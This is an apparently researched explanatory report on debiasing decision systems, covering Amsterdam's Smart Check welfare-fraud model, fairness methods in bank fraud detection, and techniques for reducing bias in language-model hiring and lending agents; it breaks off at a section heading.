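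### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model of this kind. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check to take over from caseworkers the job of choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases.

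The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what produced a score. It had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Sex and ethnicity were not among them, and the city also left out postcodes as a likely proxy. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that labelling them had required subjective judgement by staff.

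The first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. It was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by every rate compared earlier except the false discovery rate. The city judged the model by the share of each whole group that it wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on predictive efficiency.

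The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations seldom do before they automate a task. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

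The city then reweighted the training data by Western or non-Western nationality, in the same direction as in the table of groups A and B. It gave applications labelled as worth investigating less weight if the applicant was non-Western and more if the applicant was Western. It did the reverse for the other applications.

This worked on the city's chosen measure, as the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected from the proofs about conflicting measures. The model also still wrongly flagged men more often than women, because the city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality.

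The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

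The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The city's register entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats almost all groups more equally than staff do.

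### Why the bias reversed

The city used the same reweighted model in its final test and in the pilot. In the test, the model treated the nationalities about equally and wrongly flagged more men. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch people. The weights alone can't explain that change, so the cause must include differences in the applications, differences in how investigators judged them, or chance.

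The applicants in the pilot plausibly differed from the people in the training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The weights removed the link between nationality and fraud among people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. Among all applicants, that link may have been weaker or even reversed, in which case the weights would have overcorrected. The people who applied in summer 2023 may also have differed from those who applied a year or two earlier. Because the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, the city had no human decisions from the same period to compare with the model's. Running the first, unweighted model on the same applications would help distinguish the two explanations. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the applicants had probably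 changed.

The threshold explains the number of investigations better than it explains which group was wrongly flagged more often. A threshold of 0.56 suits data in which half the cases deserve investigation, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that it was too low for live use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but it would have changed which group fared worse only if one group's wrong flags were concentrated just above 0.56.

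Differences in error rates between groups can arise by chance, which has received too little attention. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women were wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.62, so the true rates could be equal. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same 22% difference would barely be statistically significant.

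A scoring model can be unfair by chance alone. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) used a bank's data on fraudulent account applications and assigned applicants to two groups at random, so that group membership meant nothing. Over ten repetitions, the models were fair on average, but when one group was very small, individual models could be seriously unfair to either group. A correction can also appear to work by chance, so *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) recommends statistical tests. In its credit data, random forests looked fairest in the original, unbalanced sample, but gradient boosting looked fairest after the researchers balanced the groups.

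There is better evidence that correcting for one attribute made things worse for another group. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely to be flagged than other honest applicants, and the gap grew after reweighting. That happened before the pilot, when only the weights had changed, so reweighting is the likely cause. The model had no nationality input, so the weights could work only by changing the influence of inputs such as assets and addresses, which may also be related to parenthood. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off.

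The figures the journalists obtained are not detailed enough to check that warning. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself. It returned totals for eight separate divisions of the applicants, such as men and women or Dutch and non-Dutch, but not for combinations of them. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers. However, the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. The figures are therefore credible evidence of the broad pattern, but not of small differences between versions of the model.

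### Debiasing in financial fraud

Bank fraud detection offers more controlled evidence because researchers can train many models on the same cases. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal et al., 2022) presents six Bank Account Fraud datasets, each with one million artificial applications produced by a generative model trained on a real bank's records. About 1% of the applications are fraudulent, and the bank refuses to open an account for anyone who is flagged. Without debiasing, and with a threshold that flagged 5% of honest applicants overall, the best models were more than three times as likely to flag an honest applicant over 50 as a younger one.

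In two of the datasets, the link between age and fraud changes from the six months of training data to the two months of test data. Models caught less fraud in these datasets than in similar ones without this change, and the models that did best on the stable base dataset were often not the best on these two. A developer who picks a model by its results on past data, as Amsterdam did, risks choosing one that will not be the best if such a link changes.

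Some debiasing methods fail completely because fraud is rare. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) tested one that re-encodes the data to hide group membership while keeping what is useful for prediction. When trained on the original mix of cases, it flagged nobody, but was still 99% accurate because almost none of the cases were fraudulent.

Yalcin and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that half the cases were fraudulent and half the applicants were 50 or over. The method then flagged older applicants only 1.18 times as often as younger ones, but it caught just 53% of the fraud, and 98% of its flags were wrong. Its accuracy of 72% implies that it flagged about 28% of honest applicants, while the banks in these studies tolerate 5%, so near-equal treatment did little to help either age group.

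Constrained training did much better in Cruz and colleagues' tests on more than 500,000 real account applications. They set every model to flag 5% of honest applicants. In the table, a fairness score of 100% means the age groups had equal false positive rates.

| Training method | Fairness score | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 67% | 61% |
| FairGBM | 88% | 66% |
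| Grid search over penalties | 98% | 24% |
| Random search over penalties | 85% | 37% |

FairGBM seems to improve both fairness and fraud detection, but this is partly due to how Cruz and colleagues chose the models. For most methods, they trained 100 versions and picked the ones with the best combined score, in which fairness counted for a quarter. Ordinary training produced few fair versions, so this rule selected some that caught less fraud. When fairness counted for only 5%, FairGBM was still fairer and there was no significant difference in the fraud caught, so it seems to reduce fraud detection little, if at all. The other two methods missed most of the fraud.

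That comparison left out separate thresholds. Cruz, who was FairGBM's lead author, and Hardt later ran thousands of evaluations on several datasets for *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They found that taking the most accurate model and adjusting its decisions by group afterwards matched or beat every other method they could test. This is strong evidence against the common textbook view, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that intervening during training typically gives the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness.

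Earlier studies reached other conclusions partly because they compared methods built on different underlying models, or let one method leave a larger gap between groups than another. Cruz and Hardt's result doesn't help operators who can't use the protected attribute in live decisions. For them, constrained training has performed best on fraud data.

Recent work also suggests that a single correction may not satisfy every fairness measure. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) used the Bank Account Fraud data to train models whose predictions should stay the same if only the protected attribute changed. Performance dropped noticeably on some measures, and the training did not guarantee equal rates between groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing debiasing methods on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and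 German credit records. The methods moved unfairness from one measure to another, while more accurate predictions reduced the total.

The pattern of errors can help a developer choose between debiasing and better data. In the experiments with randomly assigned groups, when one group had a higher fraud rate, its honest members were flagged more often, but the models missed less of its fraud. Simple remedies, such as equalising the recorded fraud rates, balanced the errors. When the rates were equal but one group's fraud was harder to detect, that group had more false flags and more missed fraud. Equalising the rates could not help, and hiding group membership from the model widened the gap in false flags. A developer who sees both kinds of error concentrated in one group should therefore look first for inputs that predict fraud better in that group.

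Any correction can also lose its effect over time. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked credit models through several years of data and found that racial gaps in approval varied even though the models' design stayed the same. The gaps were widest in a simulated recession, when employment had more influence on the scores. Recalibrating the scores by group as conditions changed narrowed the average gap by 2.6 percentage points without reducing the models' ability to rank borrowers by risk.

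## Debiasing a language-model agent

The developer of a scoring model controls its training data and thresholds, but an employer or lender that uses a language model has usually bought it from another company and can't retrain it from scratch. It can always change the prompt, though, and adding an instruction not to discriminate takes almost no effort. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and editing the model's internal activity require more skill and greater access to the model.

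### Anti-bias instructions

Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people and was harsher on people over 60. They then tested different instructions on the same 70 hypothetical decisions. They told the model in some versions that it was "really important" to ignore demographics, with up to four "really"s, and in another that discrimination was illegal. In a third, they explained that the full profile appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked what the model would decide from a redacted version. They also tried asking it to think aloud about avoiding bias before answering.

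The legal warning and the technical-quirk story were among the most effective instructions. Each reduced the average discrimination score across seven groups to about 0.15, equivalent to moving a 50% chance of a yes to 54%. Tamkin and colleagues also checked that the instructions had not made the decisions useless, since approving everyone would also eliminate the gaps. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones.

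Rewriting the question in another style changed the discrimination score about as much as replacing one instruction with another, so anyone who planned to rely on these instructions had reason to worry.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt resembles a real employer's. They took real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One, adapted from Tamkin's work, forbade both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups.

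The instructions seemed to work with a bare prompt, and the four open models had racial gaps of less than two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interview 11 points more often than white candidates with the same CV, up from 2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

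Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's text included phrases about people from all backgrounds, which might have explained this, but the gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases. The gaps also favoured the same groups for a job at Palantir in Texas.

Part of the increase may come from a change in how many candidates the models accepted. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates under the bare prompt and 40% under the realistic one, and the lower rate left more room for a gap in percentage points. Its gap grew more than fivefold in percentage points but about two and a half times in log-odds. The added detail still seems to have made the bias worse, but the bare prompt was also a weak test for bias.

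The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for mentions of race or gender and had GPT-4o review them, but found none. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV. It gave as reasons, among others, that her government experience was transferable and that his experience was mostly in government. An employer reading such explanations one at a time would find each reasonable.

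Two later studies also found that prompts do not reliably reduce bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried two anti-bias prompts, and neither consistently reduced gender bias. They worked best on pay, where the models favoured men. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) asked 18 models to give a rationale for their hiring choices, which tended to increase bias overall but reduced it in some models. An anti-bias instruction is easy to add, so it is worth trying, but its effect has to be measured within the agent's full prompt.

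### Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the correction does not depend on an instruction in the prompt. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, the developer prepares two copies of a case that differ only in the person's name, writes the same correct decision for both, and trains the model to reproduce it.

Preference training also tells the model which answer to avoid. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, *BiasGuard* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting bias, gives the loss as

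$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of one answer. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages departures from the frozen copy.

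Suppose a loan file shows an income of £38,000, debts of £4,000, no missed payments and a request for £10,000. With the name Claire Baker, the model approves the loan at the second-cheapest of five interest rates. With the name Latoya Baker, it approves the loan at the fourth-cheapest. The lender's own policy calls for the second. A training pair would be:

- **Prompt:** the file with the name Latoya Baker
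- **Preferred answer:** approve at rate 2
- **Rejected answer:** approve at rate 4

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If training raises the probability of rate 2 from 40% to 60% and lowers the probability of rate 4 from 50% to 30%, the loss falls to about 0.49 with $\beta=0.5$.

The lender should add the same pair for Claire Baker. If all the training pairs give better rates to people with names like Latoya's, the model may learn to favour those names instead of ignoring them. The data also need files where both women should pay rate 4, or the model may learn to offer everyone cheap loans.

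Many methods train the model to match its answer to a version of the prompt without the biasing information, treating that answer as correct. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumes such a version exists and the model answers it well. If the model wrongly marks applicants down for career breaks when it doesn't know their sex, this training will preserve the mistake. Matching answers too closely also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in one letter and "she" in the other.

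Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compare the quality of the answers instead of their wording. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and marked whether the difference should matter, as it might in a medical question. Where it should not, their training aims to reduce

$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average scores that a separate model gives to the answers for each version. The difficulty is that the scoring model may itself react to race or gender. In their tests, it scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white person or a man.

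Their remedy is to score both sets of answers under the same prompt. To compare advice for a female patient with advice for a male one, they change "he" to "she" in the man's answers and score both sets as answers to the woman's prompt. They then do the reverse. If the scoring model gives lower scores to everything written for women, it now lowers both sets equally, and any remaining gap in scores comes from the advice.

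This training narrowed the differences between groups in open-ended answers and on several benchmarks with fixed answer choices. The models maintained their overall quality and still adapted their answers when demographics mattered. The scores reflect the quality of the advice, so the smaller differences are more than a change of wording. But answering benchmark questions is very different from deciding on loan files as an agent, and the training covered only race and gender.

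Fine-tuning can also affect decisions indirectly. In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained a model to remove biased language from job descriptions on a hiring platform, where the wording influences a recommendation system. They rewarded the model for measured improvements in the recommendations, so neutral-sounding wording alone was not enough. They tested the method on a public hiring dataset and a real platform. It corrects only bias that enters through the job description, so it would not help if the recommender reacted to the candidate's name.

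### How biased feedback reaches decisions

Developers often train a language model using a reward model. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people making the comparisons hold stereotypes, the reward model can learn them.

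Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, measured this by adding known amounts of gender bias to the comparisons. A model had to recommend to a person either an occupation held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. Names and pronouns signalled the person's gender, and everything else stayed the same. When a comparison favoured the less stereotypical occupation, the researchers reversed it with probability $q$. If half the original comparisons followed the stereotype, setting $q$ to 0.4 would raise that share to 70%.

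The researchers trained reward models on the altered comparisons, used each model to pick the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, and fine-tuned language models on the chosen answers. With standard neural reward models, more bias in the comparisons led to substantially more stereotypical job recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the fine-tuning had covered only jobs. Biased feedback on one task can therefore affect decisions on another task that has not been checked for bias.

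A more restricted reward model largely prevented this. Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave, into a rubric of 329 separate criteria, of which they used 89. The reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria:

$$r(y)=\sum_k w_k s_k(y)$$

One criterion measures whether the model treats comparable people differently because of a demographic characteristic, but not which group benefits. The weights can therefore penalise unequal treatment but cannot directly reward recommending nursing to women. As $q$ rose, the share of stereotypical recommendations barely changed. Results were similar for all three fine-tuned language models.

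The protection is incomplete, because a biased preference could still get through if it correlates with other criteria, such as how confident an answer sounds. The experiment also used a fixed set of answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers as it trains, so it has more chances to find loopholes in the rubric. The task was advising people on occupations, which is related to screening applicants but not the same.

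*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) limits how differently a reward model may behave between groups during training. Developers must choose in advance which attributes define the groups, and must know or estimate which group each example relates to.

Reward training can increase differences between demographic groups even if nobody deliberately introduces bias. When Demir and colleagues trained a model with a standard method, its answers improved overall, but the gaps in quality between groups widened. The method ranks the answers to each prompt against one another but never compares the answers for a woman with those for a man, so nothing in the training corrects a growing gap.

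### Removing a direction from the model's activity

An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can change the model's internal computations while it processes a case. At each layer, the model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Information such as gender often corresponds to a particular direction in the space of these vectors. Moving a vector along that direction makes it more like the model's representations of men or of women.

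Karvonen and Marks located these directions with Tamkin's hypothetical decisions, then tested the edit on real CVs. For race, the procedure at each layer is:

1. Run the model on prompts about white people and average the activations. Do the same for Black people.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
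3. Measure how far each average lies along $u$. The measurement is a dot product, written $\langle v,u\rangle$: multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. Call the midpoint between the two averages $b$.
4. When the model processes a new case, move each activation $v$ along $u$ until it reaches the midpoint:

$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the two averages lie at 7 and 3 along $u$, so $b=5$. An activation of $(5,\,5)$ lies at $0.6\times5+0.8\times5=7$, two units above $b$. Subtracting $2u$ gives $(3.8,\,3.4)$, which lies at 5. An activation of $(1,\,3)$ lies at 3, so the edit adds $2u$ to move it up to 5. The edit doesn't change the part of either activation at right angles to $u$, where the model can store other information about the candidate.

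Setting the position along $u$ to zero is more disruptive, because zero may be far from any normal activation. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

On the realistic hiring prompts, moving activations to the midpoint reduced the gaps to less than one point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The edit also worked when the CV had no name but mentioned an alumni group. Before the edit, models had favoured members of Howard and Morehouse alumni groups over those of Georgetown and Emory. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, and the direction came from prompts that never mentioned any of the four, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who removed about half the racial bias in two smaller models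 but found that their edit carried over poorly to new prompts.

After debiasing, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted, which matters more to an employer. On the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks say these changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's 13.5-point rise. The racial gaps on these prompts were at most 11 points, and raising the less favoured of two equal-sized groups to the level of the other would increase the overall rate by half the gap, or at most 5.5 points. The edit probably made Gemma less selective in general, so an employer would have to recheck the model's acceptance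 standard afterwards.

This is the strongest evidence for any of these methods on something close to a hiring decision. But it covers only differences between Black and white candidates and between men and women, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses GPT or Claude over the internet cannot use it.

### Steering with a learned adjustment

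Editing one direction assumes that the difference between two averages is the right thing to change. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, let the training process find the adjustment instead. Their method changes an activation $h$ to

$$h+\lambda\,(a\odot h+b)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $a$. The lists $a$ and $b$ are learned, and the operator can adjust $\lambda$ from 0 (no change) to 1 (full strength) while the model is in use.

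Reinforcement learning sets $a$ and $b$. If the model usually identifies men as doctors, it receives a reward of −1 each time it does so again and +1 each time it identifies women as doctors. The rewards swap once women become the usual choice, which pushes the model towards choosing men and women equally often. A penalty keeps most of the adjustments at zero, and a limit prevents the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

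In one test, the model had to pick out, for example, the doctor from photographs of a man and a woman. If both had the same occupation, it should choose each equally often, but if only one was a doctor, it should choose that person. In a second test, which used text, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to. Bias in this test is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers, averaged over occupations.

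| Model and test | Strength $\lambda$ | Bias | Accuracy on clear cases | "Don't know" on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, photographs | 0 | 25.8% | 96.5% | – |
| | 0.2 | 15.4% | 95.7% | – |
| | 1 | 8.7% | 80.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pronouns | 0 | 60.4% | 88.5% | 13.6% |
| | 0.6 | 21.5% | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| | 1 | 5.9% | 99.7% | 45.6% |

The pronoun results are weaker than they look, because at full strength the model answered "don't know" to 45.6% of the clear cases. The 99.7% can therefore only refer to the cases it did answer. The share of all clear cases it got right fell from about 76% to 54%. A hiring agent that behaved this way would pass many more straightforward applications to staff. The larger 7B model did better. Its "don't know" answers rose from 10.9% to 17.9% as its bias fell from 53.5% to 6.6%.

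Older steering methods can reduce a model's overall tendency to stereotype while increasing bias within individual occupations. If a model always picks men as both doctors and nurses, its stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers cancel out overall, even though it never picks a woman. For Gemma-3 12B, one such method cut the overall gap from 18.3% to 8.2%, but the average gap within occupations rose from 26.5% to 30.9%. Anti-bias prompts hardly changed most models' answers about photographs, and increased Llama's bias from 30.2% to 39.2%.

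Monteiro Paes and colleagues also used the photographs in a hiring task, asking whom to hire for an occupation. But choosing between two faces is very different from comparing two CVs, and the method corrects only for gender.

Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, look for the parts of a model that produce a particular stereotype. They teach the model a made-up word that carries the stereotype, such as the name of a country whose people are "always late", while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then compare its answers about that country and real ones to find which attention heads, the components that pass information between words, push it towards the stereotype. Switching off those heads reduced stereotypes about real countries too. The study measured stereotypes in the model's writing, so it doesn't show whether the model's decisions would change.

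### Reducing one bias and worsening another

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether correcting a model's bias about one characteristic affects its bias about others. They ran 160 experiments, applying four methods to ten models and targeting one kind of stereotype at a time: gender, race, religion or profession. After each experiment, they measured all four kinds.

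Their benchmark, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence and compares the probabilities of a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an irrelevant one. The stereotype score SS is how often the model prefers the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. The language score LMS is how often it prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one. A combined score rewards both:

$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

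A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers the language score to 78, the combined score falls to about 70 even though the model is less biased.

The combined score for the targeted characteristic improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. The score for the other characteristics worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks. Chand and colleagues argue that models learn these concepts together. Writing about religion is often also about ethnicity and gender roles, so changing one affects the others.

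The methods also differed in how often they lowered the stereotype score for the characteristic they targeted:

| Method | Experiments with a lower stereotype score |
|---|---|
| Editing a few of the model's weights | 72.5% |
| Anti-bias prompt | 45.0% |
| Removing a direction in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Removing a direction in one layer | 35.0% |

In these figures, any reduction counts as a success, even one that moves a model from 50 to 40 and so biases it in the other direction. Weight editing also had by far the most variable results.

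Removing a direction worked much worse here than in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, possibly because Chand and colleagues removed the direction completely instead of moving activations to a midpoint, derived it from short phrases such as "He is" and "She is", or used smaller models (1 to 7 billion parameters). No experiment has separated these possible causes. StereoSet also has known flaws, and its religion section contained only 78 examples, so a few changed answers can shift the score a lot. The results are a good reason to test every protected group after a correction, but weak evidence of how often hiring or lending decisions would get worse.

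### Overcorrection in favour of a group

A model can also end up favouring the groups that developers meant to protect. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models in simulated hiring for 177 occupations. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In earlier experiments, human employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black candidates and 41% fewer to disabled ones, so the models reversed the racial gap and greatly reduced the disability gap.

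In the ten models available both before and after post-training, post-training increased the female advantage by 396%, the Black advantage by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages overstate the effect specific to demographics, because the base models hardly responded to anything about a candidate and post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat, while the disability penalty shrank.

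Bone and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training had no consistent effect on race or sex gaps. Much of the difference is probably because they signalled race and sex through names, whereas Wang and colleagues stated them outright. Claude 2.0 had shown the same pattern in Tamkin's tests.

The cause is uncertain. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that training against racism and sexism might have generalised too far, or that the people rating answers had unusual preferences. Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data for Olmo, an open model. Of the safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race. Examples that argued for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups whose equality is defended most often in their training data, but Wang and colleagues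 did not test it by retraining a model on different data. Gao and colleagues found that models that favour Black names also tend to favour female ones, which suggests a shared cause.

The law and the organisation's aims determine whether some preference for a disadvantaged group is acceptable. An employer who wants no preference has to test for gaps in both directions, because most of these models would pass a test only for harm to women or Black candidates.

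### Biases that survive in indirect tests

A debiased model may answer direct questions about groups without bias and still associate those groups with stereotypes. The evidence Karvonen and Marks cite for this includes a 2025 paper by Bai and colleagues, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Such studies find bias in the words that models associate with groups and in simulated decisions. Similarly, Törnberg found that models that favoured Black names penalised dialect.

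Editing a model's activity does not necessarily remove these associations. Chand and colleagues describe earlier work by Gonen and Goldberg on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. Removing the gender direction erased the bias along that direction, but stereotypically male and female words still formed separate clusters. A model could in principle use the remaining associations to treat people differently. After any correction, an evaluator should therefore test for bias with signals that the correction did not use, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges.

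### Comparing the methods

None of the main experiments measured live decisions about real applicants, so the table lists the closest evidence for each method.

| Method | Access needed | Closest evidence to real decisions | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias prompt | The prompt | Interview decisions on real CVs with changed names (Karvonen and Marks) | Gaps of up to 15 points with realistic company details |
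| Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs | The model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service | Open-ended advice and fixed-choice benchmarks (Demir and colleagues) | Covers only the groups in the training pairs, and one-sided pairs may teach the opposite bias |
| Rubric-based reward | Control over preference training | Job recommendations after planted gender bias (Gaebler and colleagues) | Bias can enter through criteria that correlate with it |
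| Moving activations to a midpoint | The model's internal activity | Interview decisions on real CVs with changed names or colleges (Karvonen and Marks) | Acceptance rates shifted by up to 13.5 points, and one model lost 3.7 points on MMLU |
| Learned steering | The model's internal activity | Choosing whom to hire from two photographs (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | Lower accuracy or many more "don't know" answers at full strength |

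## Restricting attributes and setting business rules

An organisation that cannot or does not want to change a model can still control the data the agent receives and the actions it takes. An attribute restriction stops the agent from receiving or using certain data about a person. A business rule is a fixed condition on what the agent may do, enforced outside the learned model. Neither requires access to the model's weights, and a manager or lawyer can read both.

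### What an organisation can withhold

The simplest restriction is to delete a protected field, such as sex, from the model's inputs. Redaction removes names and other identifiers from documents. A stricter policy also excludes proxies, such as the postcodes Amsterdam left out of its welfare model.

An agent that can look things up also needs limits on its tools. If a fraud-detection agent receives a claim without a name but can open the claimant's letters or search the web for an email address, it can find the name in one step. The operator must therefore build the restriction into each tool. A database query should return only approved fields, and the agent should see a case number in place of a name. The operator can log blocked requests to see which data the agent tried to get.

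The organisation should withhold the attribute from the agent but not from the agent's testers, who can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to which.

### How a model rebuilds a removed attribute

Training rewards a model for predicting the outcome. If sex helps to predict whether borrowers default, then so does anything that indicates sex.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and 4% of the women and 6% of the men would default. It withholds sex from the model but keeps three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they work in a school. Each fact is true of 70% of women and 30% of men. Within each sex, the facts are unrelated to one another and to default. Any one of them identifies an applicant's sex correctly 70% of the time. The model can combine all three:

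| Facts that are true | Share of women | Share of men | Chance that the applicant is a woman | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 18.9% | 70% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30% | 5.4% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 34.3% | 7% | 5.9% |

If $q$ is the chance that the applicant is a woman, the predicted risk is $4q+6(1-q)$ per cent. None of the three facts has anything to do with repayment, but the model raises or lowers the score based on how much the applicant resembles a typical woman. With 15 such facts, it could identify the applicant's sex correctly 95% of the time.

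The restriction here leaves the scores unequal and makes them less accurate. The average prediction is 4.6% for women and 5.4% for men, while the true figures are 4% and 6%. Women who fit none of the three facts fare worst. Their true risk is 4%, but the model predicts 5.9%, close to the true rate of 6% for men.

### Testing for a rebuilt attribute

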